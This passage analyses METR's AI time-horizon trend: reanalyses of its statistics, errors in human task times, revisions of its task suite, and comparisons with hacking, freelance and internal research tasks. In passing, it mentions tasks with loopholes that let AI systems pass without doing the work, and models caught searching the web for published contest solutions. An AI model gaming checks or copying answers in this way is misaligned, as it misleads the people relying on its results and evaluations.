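All of these checks keep METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested it on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of task length in METR's formula with a flexible function of it:

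log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, α is the system's ability, and β is a slope shared by all systems. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can be curved but never decreases, so longer tasks are never easier on average. If f is a straight line, this is METR's model with a shared slope.

The fitted f is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

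Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and lets tasks in the same family share part of that difference. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, METR's shared-slope model predicts that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts by one AI model at one task therefore provide much less information than eight separate tests would.

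To check that the bend wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models on four and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their models scored better than the straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain came largely from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of those systems' horizon estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were almost identical.

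The exponential trend remains despite these results, and Nguyen and Fithian do not claim otherwise. They found that the ability scores α from their fuller model, after a linear adjustment to fit METR's scale, match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The ability scores use a system's results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on them. Systems are therefore spaced on METR's chart much as they would be on a chart of ability, but the chart's labels in minutes are wrong in the middle of the range.

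The ability scores also show faster growth since 2024, so the flat stretch can't be the only cause. Nguyen and Fithian's scale partly addresses Gregory Lewis's complaint that nobody has a scale with equal steps, because an equal step in ability always adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given task. But METR's tasks and the statistical model define the scale, so it can't show that equal steps matter equally outside the suite.

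The flat stretch may be peculiar to METR's tasks, in which case the choice of tasks affected the level of the GPT-4-era horizons. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could produce other flat or steep stretches. If one-day and one-week tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, the measured horizon could jump from a day to a week with little improvement in ability.

### Which growth curves fit the data

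METR's straight trend line assumes exponential growth. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) tested that assumption with a Bayesian model. Like Nguyen and Fithian, Moss gave each task its own difficulty, centred on a value that depends on the task's length. Moss then modelled ability over time with four alternative curves: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve that levels off.

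With the straight line, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). That is about 131 days, the same as METR's figure for the period since 2023, so using a quite different model of task difficulty did not change the slope. But the other three paths fitted the data about as well. Moss compared the paths by how well they predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores were too close to choose between them, even though the paths gave very different forecasts.

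| Path of ability over time | One-month horizon, mean date | 95% interval | 125-year horizon, mean date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | – | Almost never |

Moss's first version used only the models in TH1.1. After Kwa pointed out that METR also had older results, Moss refitted all four paths with those included. They still fitted about equally well overall, but all of them fitted poorly around a bend in the trend just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The data supports rapid growth up to now and some change of pace around 2024, but it doesn't show whether growth is exponential, faster than exponential or about to level off, so extending the trend requires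 an added assumption.

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. When tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Tasks must therefore be much shorter for a model to have an 80% chance of completing a random one than a typical one. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this variation, because they fit it to all the tasks at each length. Moss withdrew the claim that METR had calculated the figure for a typical task, but did not withdraw the lower estimates.

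For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's was about five. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, which gave recent systems 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that Moss had treated errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, while the statistician's own horizons were based only on tasks with timed lengths. This plausibly explains much of the gap. Until someone models the human times properly, 80% horizons are uncertain by about a factor of ten, although Moss found that this shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

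### Do biased human times distort the slope?

Moss, like METR, treated the human times as known. Witkin argues that those times are too poor for any reanalysis to make the chart reliable. The original study had about three successful human attempts per HCAST task. METR recruited its human testers mainly through its staff's professional network and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Witkin argues that hourly pay gave testers a reason to work slowly, since only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. The testers also lacked the background that someone doing the job would have, which made them much slower than METR's maintainers on METR's own code.

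The evidence on pay is mixed. Kwa and colleagues thought their pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up, so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The contractors' lack of background is a stronger point, because a horizon based on newcomers' times overstates how much of an experienced employee's work an AI system could replace.

If every task length were off by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change, but Witkin argues that the errors are not uniform. Very short tasks can't get much shorter, but the right specialist might finish long ones in far less time. Correcting the times would then compress the range of task lengths and give a longer doubling time than METR's.

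Some of the evidence suggests that the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent 25–75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin correctly cites this as proof that the times are inflated. But a few minutes of reading can double the length of a ten-minute task while adding almost nothing to an eight-hour one, so the error inflates short tasks proportionally more and would make time horizons appear to grow more slowly than they do.

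METR's results on its own code also suggest this, but they include only four comparisons. On three issues that each took a maintainer five minutes, contractors took 14 to 19 times as long. On a fourth that took a maintainer 20 minutes, the contractor took about five and a half times as long, and the result still needed changes before METR could use it.

The way METR selects human attempts also tends to make long tasks look too short. It counts only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks often fewer than half succeeded. It also generally stopped people at eight hours. The HCAST contributor points out that a task that takes anywhere from one to 10 hours and a task that takes anywhere from one to 100 hours would have about the same recorded length, because only the quick finishers count. Kwa and colleagues concluded that they might be underestimating the pace of improvement.

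The estimated lengths may instead be too long. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor suggested that timed tasks tend to be easier and to have lengths that are too short, while estimated tasks tend to be harder and to have lengths that are too long. Together these errors would make the trend too steep. This is the strongest argument for Witkin's conclusion, though the mechanism differs from the one Witkin proposes.

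In METR's note on limitations, Kwa replied to the general worry about errors in task length. In the original study, multiplying every task's length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of human times had little effect on the forecasts. Kwa argued that even an error that grows with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

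If METR overstated the longest task lengths fivefold but measured the shortest correctly, a measured 10,000-fold rise in the horizon would be a true 2,000-fold rise. The true doubling time would then be longer than the measured one, because there would be fewer doublings in the same period.

| Measured rise in horizon | True rise | Measured doublings | True doublings | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
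| 10,000-fold | 2,000-fold | 13.3 | 11.0 | 21% longer |
| 75-fold (4 minutes to 5 hours) | 15-fold | 6.2 | 3.9 | 59% longer |

Kwa is right about the full range of time horizons, where even a fivefold error would lengthen METR's 196-day doubling time only to about 237 days. The same error would matter more between 4 minutes and 5 hours, which is roughly the growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. It would lengthen the 131-day doubling time since 2023 to about 209 days. If the whole error builds up above 4 minutes, both corrections apply, and most of the difference between the two growth rates disappears.

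Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham had raised this possibility for the 2025 acceleration, because METR estimated the lengths of most of its longer tasks. Kwa reports the point as a qualification to his own argument.

Something similar may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that METR also analysed. Its task lengths were annotators' estimates, and METR found that the estimates for the easiest tasks were too low compared with contractors' times. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the underestimates may explain part of the gap, because they lower the weaker models' horizons and so make the trend steeper.

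Assuming a fivefold error in METR's suite is probably too pessimistic. That is larger than the error Barry found in most individual estimates, and a systematic error would have to push nearly all the long tasks the same way. If METR overstated the length of the five-hour tasks twofold, the 131-day doubling time would become about 156 days, still shorter than in the long-run trend. If it understated their length twofold, because only the fastest people finished, the doubling time would fall to about 113 days. Timing more people on the long tasks would narrow this range, but the statistician recalls that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had any timed human attempts by early 2026.

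## What happened to the trend when the suite changed

METR revised its task suite in January 2026 and again in November. These revisions test the composition effect more directly than any reanalysis of fixed data can, because METR runs the same models on different tasks. If the doubling time changes, the cause must be the tasks or something else METR changed at the same time.

### The January revision

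For TH1.1, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised the definition or human time of 53 others. It also added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed quality checks too late for the original study. About 45% of the new suite is therefore unchanged, 23% is revised and 32% is new. The removed and revised tasks mostly had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or a loophole that let an AI system pass without doing the work.

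The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the error bars on strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on six of the 14 long tasks in the old suite and on only five of the 31 in the new one. The error bars don't include uncertainty in the task lengths, so the gain in precision is smaller than it looks.

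METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some had never been near the frontier, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The table shows the resulting doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 horizons for models before 2023 |
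| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the period since 2023, a horizon that grew 4.6-fold a year on the old suite grew 6.9-fold a year on the new one.

The unchanged long-run figure is weak evidence that the tasks don't matter. The three earliest models kept their old horizons, and the revision raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by only 0.15 of a doubling, compared with the roughly 13 doublings the line climbs between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Measuring GPT-2 and GPT-3 again would probably have changed little, since they passed only SWAA tasks and METR added none of those. The points do fit a straight line slightly less closely after the revision.

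### Older models fell and newer ones rose

The horizons of individual models show where the faster growth came from.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
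| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

OpenAI released GPT-5 877 days after the first GPT-4. On TH1, the time horizon grew 26-fold between the two models, which is 4.7 doublings, or one about every 188 days. On TH1.1, it grew 61-fold, which is 5.9 doublings, or one about every 148 days. GPT-4's lower horizon and GPT-5's higher horizon on TH1.1 each account for half of the difference.

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the end point, the doubling time falls only from 172 days to 151, and four-fifths of that change comes from GPT-4. A small change in GPT-4's success rate produces a large change in its horizon, because the horizon lies in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 1.6 times as long as the March version's on the old suite, but the two are almost equal on the new one. The November version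 is also the only model in the table whose new horizon falls outside its old interval, which ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

The small rise for Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain. It had the longest horizon, so it should have gained the most if the new tasks only stretched the scale, by about 50% if it had followed the pattern of the other models. Its old horizon was probably too high, because TH1 had few tasks long enough to limit the estimate.

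### Tasks, software or a different set of models

METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had built in 2023 to run its evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, METR ran three models on both suites with both programs. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
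|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

We can use these results to separate the effects of the new tasks and the new software. OpenAI released o3 338 days after GPT-4o. With the old tasks and software, the growth in time horizon between the two models implies a doubling every 101 days. Changing only the software shortens this to 91 days, changing only the tasks to 79, and changing both to 74. Changing the tasks therefore shortens the doubling time about twice as much as changing the software. This estimate is rough because it relies on two models and METR rounded GPT-4o's horizons on the new suite to whole minutes.

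METR similarly attributed most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old tasks with Vivaria, perhaps because Vivaria's prompts suited them better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164 with Inspect, but the difference in its scores was not statistically significant. Evidently a model's horizon can change by a third for no identifiable reason. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it, so the change of software cannot explain the 35% fall in its horizon.

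The two trends are also fitted to partly different sets of models, but this explains little of the gap between them. Fitting only the seven models in the earlier table gives a doubling time of 174 days on TH1 and 138 days on TH1.1, the same 21% reduction as in METR's own figures. The coding mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 doesn't explain the gap either, because it affected both suites.

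This leaves the tasks, which could have changed the trend in two ways. Repairing a faulty scoring program removes an error. If the program had been rejecting correct solutions, the repair would raise the horizons of the models strong enough to find them. Adding 73 tasks changes the mix, which is strictly a composition effect. METR published only the combined result of both changes, but it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it says naturally happens when it updates the pool without strict selection rules. It concedes that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

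If difficulty for AI systems rises 21% more slowly on the new suite as the time humans need for a task increases, that alone would shorten the doubling time from 165 days to 131. Neither figure is correct for software work in general, because nobody has defined the full population of tasks the suite should represent. METR says the revision made it aware of how important that definition is.

### Could the difference be chance?

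METR points out that the new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but also explains why this is misleading evidence that the two suites agree. The old interval covers how much the doubling time would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks, and many of the same models attempted both. A lucky or unlucky draw among the shared tasks moves both estimates in the same direction, so the gap between them should be smaller than the interval implies.

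The size of the overlap decides whether 34 days is a large difference. METR's intervals imply a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 13% for the old doubling time and 10% for the new one. If a and b are these standard errors and r is the correlation between the estimates, the standard error of the difference is

√(a² + b² − 2rab)

If the two suites shared no tasks, r would be zero and the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. For simple averages over the two suites, r would be about 0.52 if we count only the unchanged tasks as shared, and 0.79 if we also count the revised ones, which would make the difference between two and three standard errors. This is only a rough guide, because doubling times are more complicated than averages and the new runs add variation, but it suggests that the change is real. A better test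 would repeatedly resample the shared tasks and calculate both doubling times from each draw.

### The acceleration began on the old tasks

Revising the suite made recent progress look faster, but the acceleration was visible before the revision. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) used results from METR's original suite in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* to put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 so far. The exact figures for 2024 and 2025 are uncertain because each is based on few models.

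In METR's own figures, too, the new tasks account for a minority of the apparent acceleration. Growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as the long-run trend on TH1 and 2.2 times as fast on TH1.1. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the release of TH1.1, reports growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 110 days, almost exactly the rate already measured on the old suite for models since 2024.

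This is evidence against the strongest version of the composition explanation, that the recent speed-up appeared because METR had changed its tasks. Both suites may still favour the skills in which models improved most after 2024, since they share so many tasks and all the additions came from HCAST.

### Longer tasks in November

The revised suite soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated. Before the March correction, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 and a half hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move that estimate to something like eight or 20 hours.

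Tasks longer than 30 hours would solve this problem, but measuring how long people take to do them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would spend weeks on such a task, since some would have to leave their jobs.

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Citing The Information, Faisal adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

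Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and compares it with four months for the original chart, which would mean that growth has sped up slightly. But the original chart's doubling time was seven months, and four months is closer to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023. A doubling time of 110 days is faster than that figure but slower than the TH1.1 figure of 89 days for models since 2024. Because Faisal gives no starting date for the 3.6 months, it is better evidence that rapid growth continued than that it accelerated.

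As a rough check, the table shows what the earlier trends would have predicted for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. It extends the TH1.1 horizons of two earlier models forward at each of METR's three doubling times.

| Starting model | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14 hours | 28 hours | 76 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |

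A working week is about 40 hours, which is between the predictions of the two faster trends and well above those of the long-run trend. A 40-hour time horizon implies a doubling every 112 days when measured from GPT-5, or every 97 days when measured from Claude Opus 4.5.

On TH1.1, any horizon beyond 16 hours depended on a part of the fitted curve that had hardly any tasks behind it. If week-long tasks had required something that models lacked, such as keeping a large project consistent over many changes, the horizon would have stalled at around a day on the new tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the exponential growth continued, although models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

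### How much the new horizons depend on estimated lengths

The horizon of about a week is only as reliable as METR's estimates of how long its longest tasks take. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be, GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is about 20 hours, and the doubling time measured from GPT-5 rises from 112 days to 158. If they are half as long as they should be, the horizon is 80 hours and the doubling time falls to 87 days. These two doubling times span nearly the whole range from the fastest growth METR has reported to the pace it first found for models since 2023.

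Random errors in the human times would distort the trend less than systematic ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in those times changed doubling times by less than 10%, though it changed individual horizons much more. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. Task lengths that were estimated rather than measured may instead be too long, which would make growth look faster. The new suite relies on these estimates most for tasks about as long as the leading models' current horizons.

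Even if the task lengths are accurate, there could be another flat stretch between one day and one week, where tasks that take humans longer are no harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian warned about such stretches a month before the update. They recommended reading time horizons alongside plots of how difficulty for AI systems rises with human time, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics, which is the right place to look for such a stretch.

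The growth has continued through two revisions of the suite. One removed or altered 40% of the original tasks and added 73 new ones, and the other extended the suite to much longer tasks. A change in the mix of tasks can plausibly shift the recent doubling time by a fifth, as it did in January, but the effect would have to be much larger to produce the growth itself. The possibility that targeted training explains the growth has been tested less strictly, because Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the continuing exponential growth as growth on checkable tasks, which developers can also train on.

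## Horizons and success rates on other kinds of work

METR chose the tasks in every version of its suite, so the revisions can't show whether AI systems are improving as fast at work that METR didn't choose. Other measurements use tasks that other people wrote, in fields such as hacking, or work that a program can't easily score, such as judging an argument. AI systems do far worse at some of this work than at METR's tasks, but there is much less evidence about how fast they are improving at it.

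A shorter horizon can reflect a delay rather than slower growth. If the horizon in some field is k times shorter than on METR's suite, and both double every D days, the field is D × log₂ k days behind. A horizon ten times shorter is 3.3 doublings behind, or just under two years at METR's original doubling time of 207 days. If the field's horizon doubles more slowly than METR's, the delay keeps growing. A single measurement can't show whether the delay is fixed or growing.

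### Mathematics, computer use and coffee

Kwa and Cheng (2025) applied METR's method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. According to METR's note on limitations, they found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those on software tasks, but horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

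A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons on computer use grow as fast as those on METR's tasks, they are three to four years behind with a doubling time of 207 days, or about two years behind with the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023. The same note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The model's horizon on METR's original suite was about two hours.

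These gaps show that no single horizon describes an AI system's ability at everything. Nguyen and Fithian cite Kwa and Cheng's study and one by Mertens and colleagues (2026) as critiques of the time horizon's validity outside software. But the gaps don't show whether the trends reflect general capability or targeted training. A good programmer who could barely see the screen would also fail at computer use, so poor perception can hide gains in planning and reasoning. Difficulty in scoring doesn't explain the failures at computer use, since a program can often check whether a model saved the right file or submitted the right form.

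Showing that computer use improves more slowly could take years. Suppose its horizon doubled every 414 days while METR's doubled every 207. The gap between them would then widen by 0.88 of a doubling each year. Each horizon estimate is typically uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Comparing the gap at two dates requires four estimates, so if their errors were independent, the change in the gap would be uncertain by about two doublings. The gap would take over two years to widen by that much. Testing every model on the same tasks would shorten the wait, because some of the errors would cancel.

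### Hacking contests

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a self-funded study by software engineer Sean Peters, measured horizon growth in a second field. Peters combined five sets of tasks, 552 in all. Two sets test short terminal commands, and the other three come from capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests, a kind of task that METR's suite also includes.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Source of the human times |
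|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Peters's estimates, with some tasks done by hand as a guide |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates made with AI assistance |
| InterCode-CTF (for beginners) | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates made with AI assistance |
| NYU CTF (for university students) | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates made with AI assistance |
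| CyBench (international contests) | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Time of the first team to solve the problem |

The horizon doubled about every five months between GPT-2 and the leading models of mid-2025, which had horizons of about six minutes. At that rate, the horizon multiplies by about 5.3 each year, compared with 3.3 if it doubled every seven months.

The six-minute horizon for hacking was about a tenth of METR's figure for software. Peters suggests that hacking may suit models less well, because a single wrong step can ruin an attack and the target gives little feedback. But much of the gap may come from whose times were used to measure task length. CyBench uses the time of the fastest team in each contest, and Peters used those times as a reference when estimating the other contest tasks. METR timed newcomers, who were many times slower than maintainers when working on METR's own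 code, so a tenfold gap between elite contest teams and METR's testers would not be surprising.

The five-month doubling time is less certain than its close fit to the data (R² = 0.94) suggests. The trend line uses seven models, three from 2022 or earlier and four from June 2024 or later. Extending the line back from six minutes at that rate gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, shorter than any task in the collection. GPT-2's estimated horizon therefore depends on the shape of the logistic curve at task lengths the collection doesn't include.

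Several known errors would also change the slope:

- If the contest times are ten times too short for an ordinary expert but the times for terminal commands are right, the true horizon rose by another 3.3 doublings, and the doubling time was about four months.
- Peters thinks many of the tasks were almost certainly in the models' training data, and caught models searching the web for published solutions. Peters cites an analysis in which contamination raised scores by up to 14 percentage points. On a suite with evenly spread task lengths, that would be worth about 2.3 doublings. If it helped only the newest models, the true doubling time was about six months.
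- Peters allowed each model 15 or 25 tool calls per contest task. A limit like this is more likely to stop a model on a six-hour problem than on a six-minute one, so it probably held back the strongest models most.

None of these corrections comes close to eliminating the growth, but they leave the hacking data too rough to show whether models improve faster at hacking than at software.

The small model o4-mini slightly outperformed the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an odd result that may reflect targeted training. A commenter said this was normal for technical benchmarks, because reinforcement learning is cheaper and faster on small models. Peters thought chance was a more likely explanation, since each model attempted each task only once and few tasks were longer than ten minutes.

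### What the agreement between fields shows

METR's suite, SWE-bench Verified and the hacking tasks have different authors, and horizons grew rapidly on all three. A quirk in METR's choice of tasks could not have caused the growth on the other two. Growth across all three is better evidence against a large composition effect than the revisions of METR's suite, because those revisions kept many of the same tasks.

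Targeted training would produce the same agreement, because all three sets of tasks are checkable. An AI model graded even Peters's terminal commands. The agreement therefore doesn't help show whether the trends come from targeted training or general capability.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has the same limitation. It found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that developers have explicitly targeted both fields, where a program can easily verify the answers, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

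Progress did not accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Models cannot use external tools on this benchmark, and Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without them. If training on similar tasks caused the acceleration elsewhere, we would expect this result. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, so it might have missed a real acceleration.

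### Freelance jobs whose price didn't predict success

A system has a time horizon only if its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A system that completed 30% of both one-hour and 20-hour jobs, for example, would have no time horizon.

Something similar may be true of SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs. Kwa and colleagues describe it as 1,400 jobs from Upwork with total payouts of more than $1 million. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Writing for METR, Kwa says price should be a decent proxy for hours of work and that he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

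Prices reflect more than hours, since a client might pay more for a quick repair to a broken checkout page than for two days' work on a feature that few people use. But a moderately poor proxy for hours would only weaken the correlation with success. Among METR's tasks longer than a minute, length explains about half of the variation in success, a correlation of about 0.7 (ignoring the sign). If price had a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of hours, and affected success only through hours, we would expect a correlation of about 0.35 between price and success. In a sample of 1,400 jobs, chance typically produces a correlation of only about 0.03.

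The true figure would be lower if the jobs covered a narrower range of lengths than METR's tasks, and lower again for one model's passes and fails than for an average over many models. Even so, finding no correlation at all suggests that either price is only weakly related to hours on Upwork or length is only weakly related to difficulty in this kind of work. The second possibility would be more damaging to METR's method, which should be most reliable for software jobs like these. Timing skilled programmers on a few dozen of the jobs would help show which explanation is right. Meanwhile, success rates are a safer way to measure progress on SWE-Lancer than horizons.

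### Messier tasks

To test whether models improve more slowly at realistic work, Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the model works. They then compared the messier half of the tasks with the rest.

Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, which critics of the chart can cite as evidence that METR's horizons exaggerate what AI systems can do at work. But performance rose at similar rates in the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier half. METR can cite these trends as evidence that the growth is real. The two findings are compatible, since models can reach a given success rate later on messy tasks and still improve at the same pace.

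The comparison could have missed a fairly large difference in growth because each half had only about 52 tasks. On the whole original suite, the doubling time since 2023 had a standard error of about 13%. SWAA's short tasks contribute little to the trend in that period, so halving the number of other tasks would raise the standard error to about 18%, and the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 26%. By this rough calculation, the growth rates would have to differ by about half before the difference could be clearly distinguished from noise. The study also ended with models from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about the faster growth since then.

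A program also scored the messier tasks, which lacked much of what makes ordinary work messy. According to METR's note, all its tasks were self-contained and none involved a back-and-forth with a person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. The similar trends therefore show that moderate messiness doesn't stop the growth, as long as a task can still be checked. Kwa and colleagues accept that trends could be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

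### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Employees' work is a harder test because nobody designed it for automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and almost tripled on tasks of four to eight hours.

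We can estimate horizons from these rates by placing each group of tasks at the logarithmic midpoint of its range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a logistic curve through the two points.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
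| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 50% horizon calculated for OpenAI's tasks in October is far below the working week that recent models reach on METR's new suite. In March, the longest horizon METR had published was 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14 times the calculated figure for OpenAI's tasks. A 40-hour horizon in the autumn would be about 18 times the October figure. The rise from 14 to 18 is not clear evidence that the gap widened, because the comparison mixes models from different developers and two versions of METR's suite.

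Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He focuses on the 80% horizon, which he says grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The table shows how this can happen while success rates rise quickly. Between March and October, the fitted curve became flatter, so the point where it crosses 50% moved much further than the point where it crosses 80%. On real work, agents may fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as not knowing how a team does things, which would hold down the 80% horizon.

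However, both 80% figures in the table lie far outside the range of two to eight hours, so they depend heavily on the slope. If we use the same slope for both months, which METR found predicted its own data better, both horizons quadruple, doubling every 3.5 months. The two groups of tasks are therefore evidence of rapid growth at 50% success, but the growth at 80% is very uncertain.

Success rates also varied by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If ease of checking alone determined success, agents would have done best at writing code, because that is the work for which developers can most easily build automatic tests. The breakdown doesn't hold task length constant, so agents may have done better at monitoring because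 those tasks were shorter.

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, so changes in their choices can distort OpenAI's figures. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also learn which tasks to do themselves, which would exaggerate the progress. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

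### Tasks that need judgment

Most of the evidence so far comes from work with a fairly clear result. Lee points out that in many workplaces it isn't clear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the work is any good.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks of this kind that are relevant to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's report, in one task models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

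Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist appointed to a professorship at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The results show that a long horizon on checkable tasks, such as a week's programming, doesn't guarantee good judgment on questions such as what to measure.

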